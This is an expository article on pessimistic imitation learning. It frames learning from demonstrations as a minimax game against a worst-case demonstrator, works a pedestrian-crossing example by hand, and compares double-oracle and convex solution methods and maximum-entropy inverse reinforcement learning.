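# Assuming the worst about an unseen demonstrator: pessimistic imitation learning and its guarantees

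## What a few demonstrations leave undecided

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it, without an explicit statement of the goal. The examples never cover every situation. A car trained on a few hours of a person's driving will meet situations that did not come up in those hours, and its designers have to decide what to assume the person would have done. Pessimistic imitation learning is a family of methods that assume the worst, in one sense or another, about the unrecorded behaviour. The problem is old and still open. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes generalisation to unseen situations from limited demonstrations as the primary challenge of imitation learning.

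### A car at a crossing

Suppose a car has to copy a human driver at a pedestrian crossing. The driver is the *demonstrator*, and the program that controls the car is the *learner*. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. Three states matter here: the kerb is empty, a pedestrian is waiting, or a parked van hides the kerb from view. Each state allows two actions, stopping and driving on. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver already follows a policy, even if she could never write it down, and the learner needs one to control the car.

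The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. A car that brakes on dry asphalt nearly always stops before the line, but on ice it often doesn't. The demonstrator and the learner can have different dynamics, for instance if the driver demonstrated in a light car and the learner controls a heavy one.

An *imitation loss* measures how bad it is for the learner to do one thing where the demonstrator would do another. The designers might set it to 5 if the car drives on where the driver would have stopped, 1 if the car stops where she would have driven on, and 0 if the two agree. They are free to choose these numbers, but they cannot compute the loss in a new situation because it depends on what the driver would have done.

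The recordings hold ten approaches to the crossing. At four of them a pedestrian was waiting, and the driver stopped. At the other six the kerb was empty, and she drove on. No van ever stood there. A *feature* is a measured property of behaviour, such as speed, distance to the next car or, in this case, whether the car stopped. The *feature expectation* of a policy is the average of such a property over the behaviour that the policy produces. For the driver, the estimate from ten approaches is 0.4 stops per approach. (In longer tasks the usual definition adds up the feature over all time steps, often with less weight on later ones.)

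### Copying actions or inferring a goal

Engineers mostly train programs on recordings like these in one of two ways. One is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a map from states to the demonstrator's actions. The method is simple, and *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) points out that it needs no simulator for the learner to practise in. Cloning will have the car stop for pedestrians and pass an empty kerb. What the car does beside the van depends on how the fitting procedure happens to extend the map beyond the recorded states. The crudest version repeats the expert's action wherever it has seen one and otherwise picks at random. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this version as a baseline in a simulated grid.

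Mistakes in cloning can also compound. One slip can take the car into a state the driver never entered, where the map is least reliable and another slip is more likely. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reports a bound by Ross and Bagnell on how fast errors can grow: a program that errs at a rate ε on the states the demonstrator visits makes at most T²ε errors over T steps when it acts for itself. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 errors, one for every step, so it rules nothing out.

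*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the goal behind the actions. It infers a *reward*, a function that scores states or actions, under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice, and then computes a policy that scores well. Abbeel and Ng motivate this with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and more, and the two authors, both competent drivers, did not believe they could write down the weights. They therefore assumed only that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. If μ(π) stands for the feature expectations of a policy π, the expected score of π is w · μ(π). For a learner's policy π̂ and an expert's policy π_E whose feature expectations lie within ε of each other, and weights of length at most 1, it follows that

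|w · μ(π̂) − w · μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̂) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε.

The learner's score comes within ε of the expert's under every such weighting, including the true one, so nobody needs to find the true one. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. But if the true reward contains something that no feature measures, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the part left out.

### Too many explanations fit

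Many different policies can match the driver's feature expectation. She stops on 0.4 of her approaches, the ones where pedestrians are at the kerb. A policy that ignores the kerb and stops at random with probability 0.4 has the same feature expectation. So does one that drives past every pedestrian and stops at two out of three empty kerbs. Matching a second feature, whether the car stopped for a pedestrian, excludes both of these policies and determines the behaviour in the two recorded states, but not in the case of the van.

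The same ambiguity appears in larger problems. In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (2016), Chen, Monfort and colleagues describe a learner that matches the demonstrated feature counts by choosing at random among three quite different policies, with probabilities of 10, 10 and 80 per cent. They observe that many such mixtures match the counts equally well, and that switching between extreme policies often imitates the demonstrator poorly in practice.

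Demonstrations determine the reward even less than they determine the policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with every recording. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the general problem degeneracy: a large set of rewards exists for which the observed policy is optimal. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision, but others affect how the car drives. One reward might penalise driving past a pedestrian the driver can see, and another might penalise driving past a kerb unless she can see that it is empty. Both make all ten recorded decisions optimal, but beside the van, the car can drive on under the first reward and must stop under the second.

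A few recordings with a van in place would show what the driver does there, but they would not in general identify her reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. In a rich environment, there will also always be situations that the recordings do not cover. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object to forbidding the learner any action that it has not seen the demonstrator take in exactly the same state. They argue that in a complex environment the same state hardly ever occurs twice, and that if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe once may not be safe again.

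### Three ways to fill the gap

The car's designers therefore have to assume something about the van. Suppose they use general knowledge of drivers to assign a weight of 0.8 to the hypothesis that this driver would drive on and 0.2 to the hypothesis that she would stop.

A learner can act as if the best-fitting hypothesis were true. The likelier hypothesis is that the driver drives on, so the car drives on. The learner can instead average over the candidates. Driving on then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the car stops, although the driver probably wouldn't have. Or the learner can prepare for the worst candidate. The loss can be as high as 5 for driving on but at most 1 for stopping, so a car that must settle on one action stops.

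Averaging and preparing for the worst lead to the same choice here only because of the weights. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the expected loss of driving on falls to 0.05, compared with 0.99 for stopping, so the averaging car drives on. The pessimistic car still stops, because it doesn't use the weights and prepares for the worst hypothesis on the list, however improbable.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, criticise all three of these options for handling uncertain rewards. Optimising for the most likely reward or the average one ignores risk and can produce overly aggressive behaviour. Optimising for the worst-case reward can produce a robot that won't cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They think the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A car that detects an unknown object in its lane should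 treat it as a hazard, but an unknown floor pattern poses much less risk to a vacuum cleaner. Their method weighs the average result against the average over the worst few per cent of cases.

Chen and colleagues take the pessimistic side, though about the demonstrator's behaviour and not her reward. They object to generalising from demonstrations in an "optimistic" manner, by which they mean filling in the unrecorded part of her behaviour with something that suits the learner but that the recordings do not support. For example, the car generalises optimistically if it drives on past the van because she "probably" would have done so. They write that unknown properties of the demonstrator's behaviour should be treated "as pessimistically as possible".

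They give two reasons. The first is that each earlier method builds in one measure of error, and a guess that does well on that measure can do badly on the one the designers care about. The best-fitting guess about the van is right four times out of five, but stopping is still the better choice if a missed stop is five times as bad as a needless one. The second is that the demonstrator and learner can have different bodies. If the learner's vehicle cannot follow the driver's path and has to make a detour, copying her actions no longer works. The learner has to estimate where she would have been, and an error in that estimate affects everything it plans around it. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) repeats the argument and adds that optimistic generalisation is especially risky when the demonstrations are noisy.

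If the real driver is among the candidates, a car that assumes the worst cannot have a higher expected loss against her than the loss it prepared for. This holds even though the assumption is usually false, and Chen and colleagues concede that the real demonstrator is unlikely to be as bad for the learner as possible. Planning for a best guess gives no such limit when the guess is wrong. The limit seems a good reason for pessimism where a missed stop can kill someone, but a weak one where the worst candidate is far-fetched and guarding against it means giving up a lot.

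### What "worst case" refers to

The literature uses "worst case" for several different things, and the car at the crossing would behave differently under each.

For Chen and colleagues, the worst demonstrator is a complete policy that agrees with the chosen statistics of the recordings and gives the learner the highest imitation loss. This policy depends on what the learner does. If the learner's car drives on past the van, the worst demonstrator is a driver who would stop, and if the car stops, it is a driver who would have driven on. Neither driver has to be malicious or incompetent.

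Cohen and colleagues define an imitator without using a loss. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives the driver a 0.9 probability of stopping beside the van and the other gives 0.3, the car stops with probability 0.3 and drives on with probability 0.1. No actual driver could have these probabilities, because they add up to only 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the imitator asks the driver to choose.

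Brown and colleagues discuss worst-case rewards, where the learner is pessimistic about the demonstrator's goal. It assumes that, of all the rewards that explain the recordings, the true one is the least favourable to its own plan. The learner can end up acting unlike any plausible demonstrator, because its designers judge it by its score, not by its resemblance to her. Some recent work applies the worst case to the dynamics instead. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) keeps the demonstrator's policy fixed while an adversary picks transition probabilities within a set distance of the original ones.

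In pessimistic imitation, the learner trusts the recordings and assumes the worst only about what they leave undecided. Corrupted or malicious demonstrations pose a different problem, because the learner has to find the bad recordings and discount them. The method of Hussein and colleagues does this by giving them a weight of zero.

### Where the idea comes from

The game between a learner and a worst-case demonstrator comes from information theory. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described an observer who chooses a code for the states of a physical system and a second player, "nature", who chooses the probabilities of those states. From the distributions consistent with what the observer knows, nature picks the one least favourable to the observer, whose loss is the length of the code. Topsøe used this game to account for the maximum entropy principle,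 a standard rule for choosing one distribution among many that fit. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended the result from code length to a broad range of losses, but warned that minimax approaches have problems. Chen and colleagues then replaced nature with a demonstrator and the code with a policy. The imitator that asks for help comes from a separate line of work. Sunehag and Hutter had designed an agent that explores by assuming the best about its environment. Cohen and Hutter reversed that assumption in 2020 with an agent that maximises its reward in the worst of the world-models it still considers plausible and sometimes defers to a mentor. Two years later, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied the same caution to models of the demonstrator.

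## The game between learner and worst-case demonstrator

Chen and colleagues set up imitation as a game between two players. One is the learner. The other is an *adversary* that takes the demonstrator's place and chooses how she behaves wherever the recordings leave that open. Nobody plays the adversary's part in reality: a program works out both sides in advance, and the learner then acts on its half of the solution. In the notation of their Definition 3, the learner's problem is

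min_π̂ max_{π̌ ∈ Ξ} E[ Σₜ loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) | π̌, τ, π̂, τ̂ ],

where the sum runs over the time steps from 1 to T.

A hat marks the learner's policy π̂, dynamics τ̂ and state Ŝₜ at step t. An inverted hat marks the policy π̌ and state Šₜ of the demonstrator that the adversary invents. This invented demonstrator moves under the real demonstrator's dynamics τ, which the designers have to know. E is the average over all the randomness in the policies and dynamics. The imitation loss compares only states, but designers who also care about actions can include the action just taken in the state.

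Ξ is the *constraint set*, the set of demonstrator policies that agree with the recordings. In the version that Chen and colleagues take from inverse reinforcement learning, a policy π̌ belongs to Ξ if

E[ Σₜ φ(Šₜ) | π̌, τ ] = c̃,

where φ(s) lists the features of a state s and c̃ is the feature expectation measured in the recordings. The recordings enter the game only through c̃, so two sets of recordings with the same averages produce the same game. If the designers measure few features, Ξ is large and the adversary has a lot of freedom.

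For each policy the learner might adopt, the inner max gives the loss under the worst-case demonstrator in Ξ. The outer min gives the lowest such loss, and the policy that achieves it is the *minimax policy*. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the adversary gains whatever the learner loses.

### Why the players act independently

In the expectation, the demonstrator and learner act in two separate copies of the task, so neither player's actions influence the other's states or actions. The probability of a joint course of events is the probability of the demonstrator's states and actions multiplied by the probability of the learner's. This fits the purpose because the driver is not on the road with the car. The loss depends on where she would have been at this moment if she had been driving, and that can't depend on what the car did earlier.

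The adversary chooses its demonstrator knowing the learner's policy, including any probabilities in it, but not which actions the learner will draw. The learner can therefore benefit from randomizing. In the parked van example, the loss is 5 for a missed stop and 1 for a needless one. A car that always stops can lose 1, while a car that stops with probability 5/6 has an expected loss of 5/6 against either driver. The minimax policy therefore in general assigns probabilities to actions instead of always selecting the same one.

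Independence also makes the game easier to analyze. The expected loss at each step depends only on each player's state probabilities at that step, and it is *bilinear*, meaning linear in either player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. For finite games of this kind, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The theorem also guarantees that the value of the game is the same whether the min or the max comes first.

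### The crossing by hand

Take a simpler crossing and a different driver. There is one state and one time step, and the driver can stop (speed 0), go slowly (speed 1) or go fast (speed 2). The recording equipment stored only her mean speed, which was 1.5. The imitation loss is 4 for each level by which the car is faster than she would have been, and 1 for each level by which it is slower:

| | Driver stops | Driver goes slowly | Driver goes fast |
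|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Car goes slowly | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Car goes fast | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that the driver stops. For the mean to be 1.5, she must go fast with probability 0.5 + q and slowly with probability 0.5 − 2q. Probabilities can't be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.25. The constraint set therefore ranges from a driver who never stops and divides her time equally between slow and fast to one who stops a quarter of the time and otherwise goes fast.

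The car's expected losses follow from the table:

- stopping: (0.5 − 2q) × 1 + (0.5 + q) × 2 = 1.5
- going slowly: q × 4 + (0.5 + q) × 1 = 0.5 + 5q
- going fast: q × 8 + (0.5 − 2q) × 4 = 2

An optimistic learner assumes q = 0, so it goes slowly and expects to lose 0.5. If q is 0.25, its expected loss is 1.75. The minimax learner stops, and its expected loss is 1.5 for every q. Mixing actions doesn't help it, because at q = 0.25 both alternatives are worse than stopping. A learner that averages over all values of q with equal weight also goes slowly, because it expects to lose 1.125 by doing so. Stopping is better than going slowly only if q is above 0.2.

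The expected loss of stopping is constant because it equals the driver's mean speed, which the recordings fix. They also fix the expected loss of going fast, which is four times the shortfall of her mean speed from 2. Only the expected loss of going slowly depends on q, the share of approaches on which she stops, which nobody measured. If the equipment had also counted stops, as a second feature, and found them on 5 per cent of approaches, q would be 0.05, going slowly would have an expected loss of 0.75, and the minimax car would go slowly as well.

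Even a learner that knows the driver's policy completely should not always copy it. Suppose that q = 0, so the driver goes slowly half the time and fast half the time. A car that does the same, but chooses independently of her, has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, because it often goes fast when she would have gone slowly. A car that always goes slowly has an expected loss of only 0.5. In the game, the learner seeks the policy with the lowest loss against the demonstrator, and whether that policy resembles hers depends on the loss function.

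### Different bodies

The formula contains two sets of dynamics because the learner may not be able to do what the demonstrator did. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that must imitate a slower robot able to walk over barriers. The adversary must match the measured features under the demonstrator's dynamics, while the learner plans under its own. The loss compares their behavior, so it must use properties that both bodies have, such as position on a map.

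Suppose the car at the crossing has poor brakes. When it tries to stop, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise rolls on slowly. The constraint set stays the same because the driver's car has not changed. Braking now has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 5q) = 1.3 + q. This is at most 1.55, so braking is still the minimax choice, but the car can no longer guarantee an expected loss of 1.5 or less.

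Chen and colleagues assume that the designers know both sets of dynamics. Other work covers the case where they don't. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound how much performance a learner can lose when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The bound grows with the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. They also propose a learner that is robust to this mismatch and test it on finite and continuous problems. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) covers a learner that trains only in a simulator and sees the expert's states but not her actions. The learner tries to match the expert's state transitions under the worst dynamics in a given set. Both papers take the demonstrations as given and treat the learner's environment as uncertain.

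### Turning the constraint into a reward

In the crossing example, the constraint set was a line segment and the solution took a few lines of arithmetic. The constraint is harder to handle in larger problems because it links all the adversary's choices. If the adversary changes how the imagined driver behaves at one junction, it has to make a balancing change elsewhere to keep the averages right.

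Chen and colleagues remove the constraint with *Lagrange multipliers*, a standard device that replaces a constraint with a price. Their Theorem 3 turns the game into

min_w min_π̂ max_π̌ E[ Σₜ ( loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) + w · φ(Šₜ) ) ] − w · c̃,

in which the adversary can choose any policy at all. The vector w has one weight per feature. To see why this works, imagine that w is chosen last, by someone on the learner's side. If the adversary's feature averages differed from c̃, a suitable w could make the extra term as negative as desired, so the adversary would do best to match them. Because the payoff is bilinear, w can come first instead without changing the value of the game. At the right w, the adversary has an optimal policy that matches the recordings even though nothing forces it to.

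For a fixed w and a fixed learner's policy, the adversary then faces an ordinary planning problem with a reward for each state s:

reward(s) = E[ loss(s, Ŝₜ) | π̂ ] + w · φ(s).

The first term rewards the adversary for being where the learner will do badly. The second rewards or penalizes it for each feature, according to the weights w. To find the weights, a program starts with w = 0, then repeatedly solves the game, compares the adversary's feature averages with the measured ones, and lowers the weight of any feature whose average is too high. Because the problem is convex in w, this procedure can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

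The crossing has one feature, speed, and therefore one weight, w. With w = 0, the adversary's best policy is to stop with probability 0.2 and go fast with probability 0.8. Its mean speed is then 1.6, slightly above the measured 1.5, so the program lowers w. The mean stays at 1.6 until w reaches −1, where the minimax car always stops. Against a stationary car, the adversary's speeds of 0, 1 and 2 produce losses of 0, 1 and 2, and the weight term subtracts the same amounts from its payoff. Every speed therefore gives the adversary a net payoff of 0, and a mixture with mean 1.5 is as good as any other. Subtracting w · c̃ adds 1.5, so the value of the game is 1.5, as in the calculation by hand.

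The learned weight w depends on the imitation loss as well as on the driver's behaviour, so it doesn't reliably describe what she wants. If the designers swapped the two penalties at the crossing, making them 4 per level for being too slow and 1 for being too fast, w would change from −1 to +1 with the same driver and the same recordings. Bashiri and colleagues suggest using the learned weights as a reward and computing the best policy for it with a standard planner. At the crossing, a weight of −1 would then mean that the driver dislikes speed, and someone who only disliked speed would always stop.

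The two readings are more alike when the demonstrations are consistent. Chen and colleagues consider a demonstrated trajectory whose features lie at a corner of the range that policies can reach. With a little regularisation, their method finds weights under which that behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. If the features lie inside that range, like the mean speed of 1.5, the adversary has to mix several policies, and the weights determine which ones compete closely enough to be included.

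### Adding one best response at a time

Even without the constraint, the game is far too large to write down as a table like the one for the crossing, with a row for each *deterministic* policy of the learner and a column for each of the adversary's. Such a policy names one action for each state at each time step, and any policy that involves chance amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. With |A| actions, |S| states and T steps, there are |A| to the power |S|T deterministic policies. On a 9-by-9 grid with four moves and 16 steps, enough to get from one corner to the opposite one, this is 4 to the power 1,296, a number with 781 digits.

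Chen and colleagues therefore use the *double oracle* method, which builds only the part of the table that matters. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* to help a robot cross a building without being seen by hidden sensors. The robot picks a route, the opponent picks where to put the sensors, and both choose at the start. Two sensors in 100 possible places give 4,950 arrangements, and the number of routes is much larger. But if one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best response is easy to find, and for the robot this is ordinary route planning.

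The method first solves a very small table. It then finds each player's best response, in the full game, to the other player's strategy in that solution. If a response improves on the current result, the method adds it to the table and solves again. When neither player can improve, the table's solution also solves the full game.

In the crossing example with w = 0, the steps start from a table in which both car and driver can only go slowly, so the loss is 0.

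1. The adversary's best response to a slow car is a driver who stops, which brings a loss of 4. Add that column.
2. The car's best response to a driver who stops is to stop too. Add that row. In the table of two rows and two columns, the car now stops with probability 0.8, the driver stops with probability 0.2, and the expected loss is 0.8.
3. Against this car, a driver who goes fast brings a loss of 1.8. Add that column. The car now stops with probability 0.6 and otherwise goes slowly, the driver stops with probability 0.2 and otherwise goes fast, and the expected loss is 1.6.
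4. Going fast would also cost the car 1.6, so it has nothing to add, and neither does the adversary.

The program never had to enter the row in which the car goes fast. This saves little work in a table of nine entries, but it can save a great deal in a large game. Chen and colleagues compute each best response by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. By their estimate, this takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. They assume that the mixtures stay small, so that planning takes most of the time.

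The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round adds at least one. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually suffice in practice, even in games far too large to enumerate. They also construct games in which the method is extremely slow. In one, two players each choose a number and the larger number wins, with a bonus if it is larger by exactly one. The bonus makes it best to choose one more than the largest number in the opponent's current mixture, so from a random start the table grows one number at a time. If the players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, using k digits, the game needs only about k states, but the number of rounds grows like 2^k.

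Their result doesn't carry over directly to imitation, because the payoff in the number game depends on how the players' whole sequences of moves compare, whereas the imitation loss adds up separate comparisons at each step. Still, nobody seems to have proved that the double oracle is fast for the imitation game, and Bashiri and colleagues object that it may have to solve exponentially many planning problems. The program also has to find a new equilibrium every time it adjusts w.

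### State-action probabilities in place of policies

Bashiri and colleagues avoid the large table. Because the loss adds up over time steps and the players act independently, the expected loss depends only on how often each player takes each action in each state at each step. Two drivers can have the same frequencies even if one tosses a coin in the morning to decide whether to drive slowly or fast all day, while the other tosses a coin at each crossing. Their expected loss is the same, so the program does not need to distinguish them.

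They write pₜ for the list of the learner's state-action probabilities at step t and qₜ for the demonstrator's. The expected loss at that step is pₜᵀ L qₜ, where L is a table of the losses for every pair of state-action combinations. The feature averages are also simple sums over qₜ. The game becomes

min_w max_Q min_P [ Σₜ ( pₜᵀ L qₜ + wᵀ Φ qₜ ) ] − wᵀ μ̃,

where P and Q stand for the two players' lists over all steps, Φ holds the features of each state-action pair, and μ̃ is the measured feature expectation, previously c̃. The calculation by hand at the crossing already took this form, with q, 0.5 − 2q and 0.5 + q as the driver's list.

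Not every list of numbers comes from an actual policy. The probability of being in a state at one step has to equal the total probability of arriving there from the step before:

Σ_{s,a} Pₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_a Pₜ₊₁(s′, a) for every state s′.

These *flow constraints* are linear, so the problem remains convex. Dividing the solution's probability for each state-action pair by the total for its state gives a policy. McMahan and colleagues had already represented policies by frequencies for their robot in 2003.

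Each player now needs |A| × |S| × T variables. On the 9-by-9 grid that is 5,184 variables, instead of one probability for each of the 4^1,296 policies. If the designers want a stationary policy, which doesn't change from step to step, they can remove the factor T by using the expected number of visits to each state-action pair over the whole run.

To solve the problem, Bashiri and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖². The best w then has an explicit formula, and substituting it leaves the adversary with

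max_Q − (1/2λ) ‖μ̃ − Φ Σₜ qₜ‖² + min_P Σₜ pₜᵀ L qₜ.

A penalty on the squared error replaces the requirement that the adversary match the measured averages exactly, and a larger λ reduces this penalty. The program improves Q in small steps, after each step moving Q back to the nearest list that satisfies the flow constraints. It finds the learner's best response by linear programming.

Bashiri and colleagues compared this method with the double oracle on simulated grids like those of Chen and colleagues. They averaged the training times over eight repetitions:

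| Size | Convex method (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 |

Bashiri and colleagues do not define "size", but the figures fit the number of grid cells times the number of steps. Both methods reached nearly the same cost every time. The convex method was always faster, about 4 times faster at size 3,500 and more than 20 times faster at size 1,024. They conclude that it scales very well, but this seems overstated, because its training time grew about 147-fold between sizes 1,024 and 5,500, while the double oracle's grew 35-fold. The double oracle also showed no sign of the exponential growth they warn about, at least on these grids. The table supports the claim that the convex method saves a lot of time in practice, but not the claim that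 the double oracle fails at sizes the convex method can handle.

The designers still have to know the dynamics or estimate them well, because the flow constraints contain the probability of reaching each state from every other. The number of states also has to be small. If five quantities describe a traffic situation and each can take 100 values, there are ten billion states, which is too many even if the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of states. The table L is larger still, because it has an entry for every pair of state-action combinations, or about 105,000 entries on the 9-by-9 grid, although a simple loss such as distance need not be stored in full.

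Bashiri and colleagues also use the same dynamics for both players, so their version as written doesn't cover a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's. This looks easy to fix, because each player could have its own flow constraints and the problem would still be convex.

### Attempts to scale up

When there are very many states, the usual approach is to represent a policy with a neural network that computes action probabilities from a description of the state. Bashiri and colleagues left this to future work in 2021, and no neural version of their game seems to have appeared since. Such a version poses a theoretical problem as well as an engineering one. The expected loss is bilinear in the players' probabilities but not in a network's parameters, so exchanging the order of the players is no longer justified, and finding an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

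*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) generalised the double oracle so that neural networks learn the best responses by trial and error. Zhang and Sandholm note that variants of this approach have succeeded in StarCraft and in a version of the board game Stratego. In principle, one network could learn to be the worst-case demonstrator and another the best imitator, with the outer loop adjusting w as before. Each best response would be approximate, though, and a badly trained adversary would find a demonstrator who is not the worst, so the learner would underestimate its highest loss. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that responses to equilibrium strategies may not generalise to parts of a game that those strategies never reach.

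Neural networks are common in other games between an imitator and an adversary, but the adversary in those games doesn't choose the demonstrator. In *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), it chooses a function that scores states and actions, and tries to make the learner's average score differ as much as possible from the expert's. The expert's score comes from the real demonstrator rather than one the adversary makes up. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) scales up to continuous problems, but its learner guards against uncertainty about the reward. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, the adversary chooses the dynamics, and the learner picks a setting of a *behaviour foundation model*, a system that already contains a family of policies. Success in these games is weak evidence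 of how well the game against a worst-case demonstrator would scale.

The distinction is hard to spot from the names. Bashiri and colleagues call their method distributionally robust imitation learning. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, use nearly the same words for a drone controller that must cope with shifts between training and flight conditions.

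*ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest later relative, and it uses no neural networks. Its constraint set contains every policy that takes the recorded action in each recorded state, whatever the averages. For the car in the first version of the crossing, this would fix what the driver does at an empty kerb and for a waiting pedestrian, but not what the driver does for the van. The adversary picks both an expert from this set and a reward to maximise how far the expert outscores the learner. This game reduces to a linear program, although it looks harder than the game of Chen and colleagues. The worst reward always lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and with k features there are only 2k corners to check.

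Doko and colleagues chose this constraint set because recordings often show states in the wrong proportions, for instance when a teacher concentrates on the difficult ones. But ignoring the proportions loses information. In one of their examples, an expert starts in a state with two exits, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one. The recordings repeatedly show her in the good state and never show any other. This shows which exit she took, but the basic method has no recorded action for the starting state, so it chooses each exit half the time. Constraints on feature averages would have identified the correct exit. Doko and colleagues also offer a variant with these constraints for cases where the proportions can be trusted. Like Bashiri and colleagues, they leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

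## Maximum entropy as one kind of worst-case assumption

Designers have to choose an imitation loss for the game between learner and adversary. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older and much more widely used method, picks the most random behaviour that matches the measured averages, without an explicit loss or adversary. This behaviour also solves a game against a worst-case demonstrator for one particular loss.

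### Entropy and logarithmic loss

Suppose someone has to forecast the driver's speed at the simple crossing, where she can stop, go slowly or go fast and her mean speed is 1.5. The forecast f assigns a probability f(x) to each speed x. If speed x occurs, the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss, is −log f(x), measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The loss is 1 bit if the forecast gave that speed probability 1/2, 3 bits if it gave 1/8, and infinite if it gave 0.

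If the speeds really have probabilities p(x), then no forecast has a lower expected log loss than p itself. The loss that remains is the *entropy* of p:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the driver is to someone who knows how likely she is to choose each speed. It is 0 if she always chooses the same speed and 1.58 bits if she is equally likely to choose any of the three.

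Under the *maximum entropy principle*, the forecaster chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) credit E. T. Jaynes with promoting the principle from the mid-1950s. At the crossing, the drivers who fit the facts differ only in q, the probability of stopping, which lies between 0 and 0.25. Their entropy is 1 bit at q = 0 and 0.81 bits at q = 0.25, and it peaks at 1.30 bits when q is about 0.116. The maximum entropy driver therefore stops with probability 0.116, goes slowly with probability 0.268 and goes fast with probability 0.616.

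### Why the most random driver is the hardest to predict

These three probabilities follow a pattern. Each is about 2.3 times the one before. In general, under mild conditions, the maximum entropy distribution for given averages has the exponential form

p*(x) = exp(α₀ + α · t(x)),

where t(x) lists the measured properties of x, here only the speed, and the numbers α₀ and α make the probabilities add up to 1 and the averages come out right. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the log loss of the forecast p* is a straight line in the speed. It is 3.105 bits if the driver stops and falls by 1.203 bits with each level of speed.

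The loss of p* is a straight-line function of speed, so its average depends only on the average speed, which is 1.5 for every driver in the constraint set. The expected loss of p* is therefore 3.105 − 1.5 × 1.203 = 1.30 bits for any value of q. Stopping had a constant expected loss in the original game for the same reason.

Grünwald and Dawid derive the rest as follows. A driver's entropy is the lowest loss any forecast can have against her. Since p* loses 1.30 bits against every driver in the set, none of them can have an entropy above 1.30 bits. One driver in the set follows p*, and any other forecast loses more than 1.30 bits against her. So p* is the minimax forecast, and the highest entropy equals the lowest worst-case loss.

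Topsøe had proved this for codes in 1979, along with a lower bound on how much worse a different choice does. In terms of forecasts, the worst-case loss of any f is at least the maximum entropy plus the extra loss that f has against p*. A forecast of one third for each speed loses 1.58 bits whatever the driver does, 0.28 more than necessary. A forecast based on q = 0 loses only 1 bit if the guess is right, but its expected loss is infinite if the driver ever stops. *Why maximize entropy?* presents the same idea as a game with God, who announces the constraints and then penalizes the player for a bad guess.

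### From one crossing to whole journeys

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the principle to sequences of decisions. They wanted to model how people drive through a road network, using data that were noisy and imperfect. Their model gives each trajectory ζ, a complete sequence of states and actions, the probability

P(ζ) = exp(w · φ_ζ) / Z(w).

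Here φ_ζ is the sum of the features along the trajectory, w holds the reward weights, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability grows exponentially with the reward. A slightly worse route is therefore somewhat less likely than the best one, whereas it would have zero probability under a model in which the driver always takes the best route.

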